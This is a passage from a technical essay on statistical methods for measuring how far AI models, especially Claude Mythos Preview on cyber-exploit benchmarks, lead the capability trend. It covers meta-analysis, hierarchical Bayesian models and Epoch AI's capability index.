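Here μ is the average lead, uⱼ is a shift shared by all of tester j's evaluations, vᵢⱼ is specific to one evaluation, and eᵢⱼ is measurement error. If AISI's set-up favours the new model, uⱼ captures the effect, and AISI's results at four difficulty levels no longer count as four independent confirmations. But public cyber results come from only a few testers, so estimating how much testers differ is even harder than estimating τ² from five evaluations.

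Robust variance estimation avoids modelling the correlations. The analyst adds up the errors within each group of related evaluations before squaring them, so the estimated variance is larger when those errors point in the same direction. Miller's correction for questions about the same passage works this way. The method normally needs dozens of groups, or at least a correction for having few, so it suits a benchmark with 588 passages much better than a pool with three testers.

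Neither method can detect an error shared by every evaluation, so the analyst has to estimate its size from other information and add it to the variance. For example, if the model's date is uncertain by half a month, the random-effects interval for the five leads widens to between −0.5 and 3.9 months.

A Bayesian hierarchical model starts from a prior, a probability distribution that states what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. It also estimates each evaluation's own lead by partial pooling, which moves each result towards the average, and moves noisy results furthest. A simple version uses the random-effects estimates above:

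| Evaluation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed lead (months) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| After partial pooling | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Partial pooling reduces the model's lead on E by more than half because that lead has a large standard error and the other four leads are smaller. This is sensible if the result on E was partly luck. But if E is the only evaluation that tests a skill in which the model really jumped, partial pooling understates the jump. A statistical model that pools within skills but not across them would reduce this problem, provided each skill has several evaluations.

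AISI researchers have built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with a wide interval because the two scores differ so much.

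Luettgau and colleagues regard Miller's approach as a good start but criticise its reliance on large samples. They say it needs roughly 20 to 30 data points per group, while a costly agent test may have fewer. They say hierarchical models suit such cases, and a later paper supports this claim. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested four methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. The paper promotes the same software package, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

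When there is little data, a stable estimate partly reflects the prior. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains is concentrated near 0.1 logits, but the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 logits apart, because thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. Five leads would not outweigh a similarly strong prior on τ, so an analyst pooling leads measured in months should show results for several priors.

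Luettgau and colleagues' *HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be risky for leads in months. Among the five leads, this rule would make A and C equivalent, because A's interval (−0.8 to 1.2 months) lies inside C's (−2.9 to 4.9). But C's interval is wide because C's estimate is noisy, and its true lead could easily be three months longer than A's. Calculating an interval for the difference between the two leads avoids this mistake.

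NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set, so a claim that a model leads on CyberGym needs a smaller error bar than a claim that it leads at finding flaws in general. NIST tested hierarchical statistical models on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that they often gave narrower intervals for the wider set than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions.

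Those assumptions can be wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses one statistical model to compare many AI models at once and includes a misspecified first attempt as a warning. In a comparison of six AI models, the analysis changed which differences in rank a reader should believe.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used 22 benchmarks to measure how much models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks each contribute to the variation in agent scores. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a set of tests ranks models. Adding any number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10, while spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. The gain from adding tasks is limited because a model's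 particular strength on one benchmark doesn't average out as that benchmark grows. Only adding benchmarks reduces its effect, just as adding evaluations to a random-effects analysis reduces what τ² contributes to the error of the pooled lead.

Several modest tests of different skills are therefore likely to improve an estimate of a model's lead more than one very large test would. However, Hardy and colleagues studied rankings, not leads over a trend. They also found that changing the scaffold could reorder the models, so more varied benchmarks do not make up for unequal test conditions.

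### The case for an informal check

Most of what is missing from the informal cyber pooling would be cheap to add:

| Step | Informal cyber pooling | Cost of the gap | Cheap addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | None mentioned | Results may influence the choices | Write the rules now for the next release |
| Search and inclusion | Public benchmarks with "enough trend data" | Readers can't check the selection | List every evaluation considered, with reasons for exclusions |
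| Standard errors | Bootstrap of each trend line | Leaves out error in the new model's score | Publish each lead with a fuller standard error |
| Pooling | Median within each draw | Doesn't separate noise from real differences | Add a random-effects mean |
| Heterogeneity | No statistic | Hides whether the lead is similar across skills | Show all the leads, and τ² with its interval |
| Missing results | No check | Unknown bias | List tests dropped since the developer's last report |
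| Certainty | A written warning | Readers may quote the number without it | Put the range and a grade beside the number |

The most valuable addition would be a table showing the model's lead on each evaluation, with its standard error. *How good is Mythos?* gives the pooled figures but not the standard error for each evaluation, so readers can't rerun its pooling as a random-effects analysis. With that table, anyone could try both fixed-effect and random-effects pooling in a few minutes, leave out an evaluation they distrust, or group the evaluations by skill.

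A full review would take much longer. In medicine, a systematic review often takes a year or more, while *How good is Mythos?* appeared about four weeks after the model's announcement. By then, GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on the cyber evaluations both had taken. A review that took a year would have come too late for a company deciding that spring how quickly to patch its software.

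A more formal analysis would not have made the data much more informative, either. With five evaluations, the random-effects model can't distinguish a lead that is the same on every evaluation from leads that differ widely, and the adjusted interval for the average is six months wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package for AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. By that standard, an analyst with five leads should only list them. That seems too strict when someone has to make a decision, since a rough average with a range that reflects its uncertainty is more useful than no average, but it is a reasonable limit on what to claim.

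Technical language can also make a weak estimate look authoritative. "A random-effects meta-analysis found a lead of 1.7 months" sounds far more reliable than "the middle of five rough estimates is about one month", although both summarise the same five numbers. *How good is Mythos?* avoids this by calling its pooling a sanity check and saying that time constraints limited its rigour.

A formal meta-analysis is more worthwhile when analysts expect to repeat the exercise. They write the protocol, the list of eligible evaluations and the code once, and can then apply them to every new frontier model. They can also run the procedure on past models as if each were new. If it often put ordinary releases two months ahead of or behind trend, a lead of 0.75 months for the next model would be unremarkable, whatever its calculated interval. This test also captures some errors that the formulas leave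 out, such as inconsistent release dates and badly chosen curves.

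## Putting all evaluations on one capability scale

The alternative to pooling months is to put all the evaluations on one scale first, as Epoch AI does with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is the inverse of the logit and converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. An AI model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and each extra point of capability adds α_b to the logit of the model's expected score.

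Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different steepness:

| | WeirdML (steepness 0.08) | ARC-AGI (steepness 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 points | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year on the capability scale. At that pace, its score rises from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A steep benchmark, where scores rise quickly with capability, separates models near its difficulty very well, but the frontier soon moves past that range.

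If the formula were exactly right and scores had no noise, the index and pooling months would give the same answer. If capability rises by r points a month, scores on benchmark b rise by α_b × r logits a month. A new model that is L points above the trend is α_b × L logits above it on that benchmark. Dividing that lead by the monthly rise gives L/r months, which is the same for every benchmark. In practice the two methods differ because scores are noisy, because AI models do better on some benchmarks than the formula predicts, and because the methods use different benchmarks and weights.

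### How overlap links an easy test to a hard one

Take three invented AI models and two tests:

| AI model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 62% |

Suppose both tests have a steepness of 0.1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 120. X scores 50% on it, so X's capability is also 120. Y's 88% is a logit of 2, which puts Y 20 points above the easy test, at 140. Y's 27% on the hard test is a logit of −1, so the hard test is 10 points above Y, at 150. Z's 62% is a logit of 0.5, which puts Z at 155. X and Z never took the same test, but because Y took both, we can calculate that Z is 35 points above X. Without Y's scores, the hard test and Z could be anywhere on the scale.

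A link like this is only as accurate as the scores it uses. If Y had scored 94% on the easy test instead of 88%, Y, the hard test and Z would all move up by 7.5 points, or more than six months of progress. If Y had scored 33% on the hard test instead of 27%, Z would move by only 2.9 points. The same error matters more when a score is close to 0% or 100%, so the best links are AI models that score well away from both extremes on both tests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, so it can link the two tests. When many models have taken both tests, the errors in their scores partly cancel.

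A plain weighted average cannot make this link, because it is comparable only between AI models that took the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes of this kind, with fixed weights. The Engineering Index gives 30% to engineering knowledge, 20% each to science and reasoning, and 15% each to coding and other knowledge work that a model does with tools. In the invented example, Y's scores average 57.5%. A weaker model that took only the easy test and scored 70% would rank above Y, although Y beat it by 18 points on that test.

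Fixed weights also make it hard to track progress over long periods. When the publisher replaces a saturated test with a harder one, every average falls, and someone has to evaluate older AI models on the new test to continue the trend line. But readers can see how much each test counts, and one model's average does not change when someone tests another model.

### Fitting the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index scores for 264 AI models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Before fitting, it corrects scores for guessing and for known faulty tasks.

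*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a smaller data set of 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. The fit used these scores to estimate about 250 unknowns, which were a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates from growing without limit.

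Because the fit compares scores instead of logits, it can use a score of 100%. Such a score raises an AI model's estimated capability until the predicted score is close to 100%, and then has almost no effect.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them, as with temperature. Adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. The original paper gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals 20/0.84, or about 23.8 index points.

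The choice of unit does not affect a lead measured in months, because changing the unit multiplies the lead in points and the slope of the trend by the same factor.

Estimates can still change for other reasons. OpenAI's o3 had a capability of 2.51 in the paper, which converts to 146.7 index points, close to the 147.1 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. But o1's score rose from a converted 141.2 points to 142.7, more than a month of progress, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index is fitted to all the data jointly, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others. An analyst should therefore take a new model's score and the trend line from the same version of the index.

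Epoch AI used to measure the uncertainty of the ECI with a bootstrap, refitting the index to hundreds of resampled data sets. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model, which starts from wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty and gives each AI model a probability distribution instead of a single best value. Epoch AI reports the mean of that distribution and its middle 90% range. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no range, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

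The Bayesian model also includes a formula for how far a score typically falls from its expected value μ:

standard deviation = 2s_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here s_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks near 0% and 100%, but capability has even less effect on the score there. For a benchmark with a noise of 10 percentage points and a steepness of 0.1, the result is roughly:

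| Expected score | Typical error in the score | Resulting error in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 4 index points |
| 90% | 6 percentage points | 7 index points |
| 99% | 2 percentage points | 20 index points |

A benchmark gets less weight when it measures an AI model's capability less precisely. In this example, it gets about one twenty-fifth as much weight when the model's expected score is 99% as when it is 50%. Saturated benchmarks therefore barely affect the index, whereas they count fully in a median of months ahead of trend. This works only if the analyst knows the highest achievable score. If faulty tasks limit that score to 85% but the analyst assumes 95%, the index treats the benchmark as unsaturated, which lowers the capability estimates for the strongest models.

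Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model may therefore not get a capability score until enough benchmarks are hard enough for it.

### From points to months

In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, a straight line through 13 frontier models rises from 137.3 points in September 2024 to about 162 in June 2026. The slope is slightly more than 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 0.86 months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 0.8 months per point. The change makes little difference, since a five-point lead is 4.3 months at the newer rate and 4.0 at the older one.

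The rate is also consistent with growth in METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI found for METR's software tasks.

Estimates of a model's lead can be imprecise. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, on April 23, 2026, and it scored 161.7 points, while the trend line was at 160.1. The difference of 1.6 points is a lead of 1.3 months. But the 90% range for its score runs from 159.0 to 164.9 points, which corresponds to anywhere from about one month behind the line to about four months ahead of it.

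Frontier models also scatter around the line. Epoch AI calculated a 90% range for the next frontier model at each date, allowing for this scatter and uncertainty in the scores. On the day GPT-5.5 Pro was released, the range was 157.2 to 164.8 points. A record-setting model could therefore be almost four months ahead of trend on the general index without being unusual. The trend has continued since then. GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page of work by Alexander Barry, who heads the team behind the index. The line, extended beyond the data used to fit it, predicted between 165 and 166 points for the first half of that month.

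### The Cyber-ECI

Only two of the 59 benchmarks in the general index, Cybench and ExploitBench, test cyber skills. Epoch AI therefore built a separate index, the Cyber-ECI, to judge Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* builds its mathematics and software engineering indices by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index and re-estimating only the AI models' capabilities, using their scores in each domain. For cybersecurity, it first adds the cyber benchmarks and refits the whole index, which places them on the common scale. It then estimates each AI model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

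This procedure makes every domain index rise at about the same pace as the general one, so the Cyber-ECI cannot show whether cyber skills are improving faster than other skills over the long run. It can still show a one-off jump by a single AI model, which is what matters for measuring its lead in months.

The analysis of June 2026 used fifteen sets of cyber tests:

| What the tests involve | Tests |
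|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles with a hidden "flag" to retrieve | AISI's exercises, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's exercises |
| Attacks with many steps, mostly on simulated networks | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Attacks on flaws in particular programs | CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench, XBOW-Web |
| Writing rules that detect attacks | CTI-REALM |
| Turning plain language into computer commands | NL2Bash |

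Most of these tests measure how well an AI model can carry out an attack. Epoch AI drew a linear trend through the results since early 2025 and obtained these leads:

| AI model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 | 1 to 5 |

If the Cyber-ECI rises at the general index's current pace, seven months corresponds to about eight points. The lower end of the interval is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. The size of the lead is much less certain, because the upper end is more than four times the lower end.

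Much of the lead comes from jumps on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. A median would hide these jumps, but they affect the index strongly because some of these tests still separate the best AI models, while Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were also too new to be included in the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

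CyScenarioBench is another test on which even the best scores are far below the maximum. A run counts as a success only if the AI model completes the whole attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released between the two, succeeded in 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none.

Epoch AI's method for calculating intervals helps explain why Mythos Preview's is so wide. The current Cyber-ECI starts from 200 refits of the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness. For each refit, Epoch AI resamples every AI model's cyber scores ten times, which gives 2,000 estimates. If the June version worked similarly, some draws would have left out ExploitGym and ExploitBench and given Mythos Preview a much smaller lead, while others would have counted both twice and given it a much larger one.

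The result also depends on what counts as one benchmark. Epoch AI entered AISI's exercises as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty, and AISI's two ranges separately. It also split OpenAI's exercises in two, so the fifteen sets became about twenty benchmarks, six of them from AISI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight. The effect on Mythos Preview's lead is probably smaller than six out of twenty suggests, because the strongest models tend to score near the maximum on easy levels, which then have little influence on the estimate.

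Epoch AI also scored two versions of Mythos Preview separately. An early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5, and the seven-month lead is for the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

The index barely measures how well AI models find flaws in source code, because no unsaturated benchmark tested this. Epoch AI therefore looked at other evidence. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. That increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model, since Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws. On curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly used other AI tools before, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The seven-month lead is therefore best read as a lead in exploiting flaws.

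Epoch AI still maintains the Cyber-ECI, and the current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the joint fit. In October 2026, the strongest open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's AECI uses the same kind of statistical model but combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic can estimate an AI model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so it doesn't have to run every test on every model. It can also see which benchmarks are too easy for a model.

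Internal benchmarks can add hard tests at the top of the scale, where public ones are scarce. But, as Anthropic warns, few AI models and evaluations link them to the public benchmarks. Suppose each linking model places the internal benchmarks on the scale with an independent error of four points. Averaging over two linking models leaves an error of 2.8 points, which is 2.5 months at the AECI's pace of 13.6 points a year. With ten, the error falls to about 1.3 points, or 1.1 months. If a new model's score depends mainly on the internal tests, most of this error carries over into its estimated lead over the trend.

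Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends on the few that are hard enough, no matter how many benchmarks there are in total.

### How well one number describes an AI model

The assumption that one number describes an AI model is not strictly true, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges, so its usefulness depends on how much it distorts the results.

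Several findings suggest that a single number can capture much of a model's performance across benchmarks. A January 2026 analysis by Emberson and Edelman in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that benchmark scores are well correlated even across domains. In the original paper, the fitted formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

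The paper also tested whether capability could predict METR time horizons. It used about 60% of the AI models with a time horizon to fit the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the fit on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. Time horizons have since become one of the inputs to the ECI, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

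These correlations are weaker evidence for leads over trend than they appear. Suppose two skills each improve by 14 points a year across AI models released over three years. Each model deviates from the trend by about three points in each skill, and the two deviations are unrelated. The two skills would still have a correlation of about 0.94, because most of the differences between models come from their release dates. High correlations therefore support using the index to compare old models with new ones, but they do not show that a model far ahead of trend in writing exploits is also ahead in other skills.

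Some AI models depart from the formula in consistent ways. In the paper, recent Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Burnham, whom the paper cites, found that two components explain most of the variation between benchmarks. The first is close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

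Domain indices show what this can do to a lead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored as follows in September 2026:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 in general capability and three points behind it in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, six points above its software engineering score, a difference equal to about five months of progress. Fable 5.1 could be ahead overall on an index with more coding tests. A specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

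The choice of tests affects comparisons between companies more than comparisons within one. Adding coding tests would raise the scores of most Claude models together, so a new Claude model's lead over the trend for earlier Claude models would change less than its lead over the industry trend.

An index can instead have several axes. With two, the formula becomes:

logit(expected score) = α_b1C_m1 + α_b2C_m2 − d_b

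C_m1 might be general capability and C_m2 a leaning towards coding. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d_b, and its own steepness on each axis. This index can represent an AI model that jumps ahead in coding but stays on trend elsewhere. However, it no longer gives a single lead in months, so the analyst has to report a lead for each axis or decide how to weight the axes.

Extra axes also need much more data. With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, one axis requires estimating about 250 values, and four require about 900. The original data set has 1,324 scores, which is roughly five per value with one axis but only about one and a half with four. A Bayesian index with four axes exists, but it also includes human test-takers, uses more benchmarks and treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker, so the extra axes alone do not explain the differences between its scores and Epoch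 AI's.

Adding axes cannot make up for a shortage of hard benchmarks. AI models far below a benchmark's difficulty all score near zero, so their scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks were too high for this reason. If an index overestimates a benchmark's difficulty by five points, the first AI model to do well on it can look up to four months further ahead of trend than it is, depending on how much the model's other scores correct the error.

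The 90% ranges are also wider for the newest AI models. The range is 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and 5.9 points for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. This is partly because GPT-5.1 is much closer to GPT-5, whose score Epoch AI fixes at 150. An AI model with too few informative scores can have a far wider range. For example, the range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8 points, a span equal to about 15 months of progress.

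Retesting older AI models on the hardest benchmarks would not help much, because most would score near zero again. The estimates improve when several models score in the middle of the range, which often requires waiting for later releases. The estimated lead of a model that has just set a record is therefore especially likely to change as new results come in.

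## Why estimates for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from under one month to seven

The two cyber estimates for Mythos Preview came out about five weeks apart. In early May 2026, *How good is Mythos?* put the model 0.75 months ahead of trend, and on June 11 Epoch AI put it about 7 months ahead. The two analyses made different choices at almost every step:

| Choice | May estimate (0.75 months) | June estimate (7 months) |
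|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | AISI's exercises and range, CTI-REALM-50 and CyberGym, if they had enough earlier scores | About fifteen sets, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench |
| Version of the model | Early checkpoint on AISI's and Microsoft's tests | The April release, scored separately from the early checkpoint |
| Baseline window | Each test's best scores before Mythos Preview | Index scores since early 2025 |
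| Near-saturated tests | Full weight; CyberGym treated as unsaturated | Little weight; CyberGym treated as nearly saturated |
| Combining rule | Median of the months | One index with one trend line |
| Interval | 90th percentile at 2.6 months | 90% interval from 3 to 13 months |
| Result for GPT-5.5 | 1.36 months | About 3 months |

The May range lies entirely below the June interval, so the random error each analyst calculated does not explain the gap. But the May range is probably too narrow, because the evaluations share some errors.

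Estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by less than two months, while those for Mythos Preview differ by more than six. Choices that affect both models in much the same way, such as the baseline window, can therefore explain only a small part of the spread in the Mythos Preview estimates.

### Two versions under one name

Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. Anthropic wrote in its system card that outside testers assessed "an early snapshot" for cyber skills, but many readers took the results to describe the released model.

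| Result | Version tested |
|---|---|
| AISI's first results on its exercises and ranges | Early |
| Microsoft's CTI-REALM | Early |
| METR's time horizon | Early |
| CyberGym | April |
| ExploitBench | April |
| AISI's later results on both ranges | April |

The May estimate used AISI's first results, CTI-REALM and CyberGym. Only the CyberGym score was for the released version, and Epoch AI considers that test nearly saturated.

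AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) identifies as the one that partners had. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the early version. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 also differs from the earlier figure, with 3 of 10 instead of 2 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the early version never finished it.

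On the Cyber-ECI, the early version scored very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview, so the same score on April 7 would be a lead of about three and a half months. About half of the seven-month lead therefore depends on which version the analyst scores. This comparison is imperfect because the two versions took different tests, which may account for some of the difference between their index scores.

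The May estimate also dated all of the model's scores to April 7, the date of the system card, although AISI and Microsoft had tested an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint was a month old by then, its lead on those tests was a month longer than the April 7 date implies.

### CyberGym and the newer exploit tests

*How good is Mythos?* called CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump. The other cyber tests had too few earlier scores to rule out a lead of several months. CyberGym had a better record of earlier scores, and Mythos Preview was almost exactly on its trend line. The model's score of 83.1% seemed to leave room for improvement, and Anthropic had described the test as more reflective of a model's ability than hacking puzzles.

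Epoch AI doubts that there was much room left to improve on CyberGym. It cites Anthropic, which found that frontier models crash the target program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. If this holds for Mythos Preview, it lost at least 12 of its 17 missing percentage points for crashing the program through the wrong flaw. Because CyberGym's instructions are unclear, a better hacker would not necessarily avoid those losses.

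CyberGym also tests only whether a model can trigger a crash, while an attacker has to turn the crash into control of the system. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits that process into 16 capabilities and tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Public models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 managed this, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

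ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym ends. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, report the number of successes out of 898, shown here beside the CyberGym scores used in the May estimate:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 120 |
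| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 157 |

Mythos Preview scored a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym but had ten times as many successes on ExploitGym. With Epoch AI's ceilings, the gap is 1.09 logits on CyberGym (95% ceiling) and 2.64 on ExploitGym (65% ceiling).

Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 is smaller and less even. Mythos Preview was ahead on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 attacked more flaws in the Linux kernel, 22 against 12. The two-hour limit on each task may have held Mythos Preview back, since it used 102 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 used 70. Lee and Brumley criticise time limits for penalising models that their providers run slowly, and limit the number of steps instead.

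Both benchmarks appeared after the May estimate, but its method could not have used them sensibly anyway, because it needs a trend line for each test. On ExploitGym, the record before Mythos Preview consists of Opus 4.6, with 15 successes in February, and GPT-5.4, with 54 in March. If the three models came out a month apart, a logit line through the first two predicts about 165 successes for Mythos Preview, so its actual 157 would put it slightly behind trend. A common scale avoids this absurd result by measuring the lead against a trend based on many tests.

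Some evidence of a jump in exploit writing was already public in April. Anthropic's system card describes a test in which models had to attack Firefox's JavaScript engine, starting from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos Preview did far better than Anthropic's earlier models. Almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it kept its lead when Anthropic removed them. The May estimate could not include this test because Anthropic reported results only for its own models, so there was no industry trend to compare them with.

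### How much each choice explains

No published rerun of either analysis changes these choices one at a time. The closest is Epoch AI's check on the ceiling for ExploitGym, which made little difference.

Using the median and giving CyberGym full weight could have lowered the May estimate by at most about 1.3 months. In the published results behind that estimate, Mythos Preview was roughly two months ahead on AISI's exercises, slightly ahead on "The Last Ones", and almost exactly on trend on CTI-REALM and CyberGym, so no way of averaging these leads gives much more than two months. The two analyses differ by a similar amount, 1.6 months, for GPT-5.5.

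Most of the remaining five months must come from new scores for Mythos Preview, either on tests that the May estimate didn't include or from the stronger checkpoint. The published figures can't show how much each contributed, because the early checkpoint has no reported scores on the new exploit tests.

Starting the baseline window in early 2025 could have made the trend steeper or flatter than the separate trends in the May estimate, and no published figure shows which. Epoch AI used the higher CyberGym score for Opus 4.6, which tended to reduce the estimated lead.

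Epoch AI publishes the processed results behind its Cyber-ECI, so anyone with some programming experience could now test these explanations. They could remove ExploitGym and ExploitBench, refit the index and see how much of the lead remains, then repeat this with other benchmarks. To reproduce the June estimate first, they would need to use the original list of benchmarks, because Epoch AI has since added others.

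The June estimate is the better guide to the exploit-writing skill of the version that partners received, although its interval is wide. The May estimate reasonably summarized the scores then available, but most of those scores were for a weaker model. Neither estimate measures the lead at equal cost. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and called it a major advance, but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

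### General capability

Estimates of the model's general capability also differ. On Anthropic's index, the AECI, Mythos Preview is 5 to 7 months ahead of a trend through the company's own models. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate concerns a different ability and a different comparison group, so the AECI result doesn't confirm it.

*How good is Mythos?* compared the model with the whole industry by estimating its score on Epoch AI's general index in three ways:

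| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit Epoch AI's model to the public scores on its benchmarks | 160.35 | About 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Convert the AECI score | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and add other benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

Removing SWE-bench Pro, the most influential benchmark, lowers the estimate from 161.5 to 160.6, or about 1.2 months ahead of trend. That is close to the result from Epoch AI's own selection of benchmarks, so most of the difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes from this one test. Memorisation may have raised the model's score on it.

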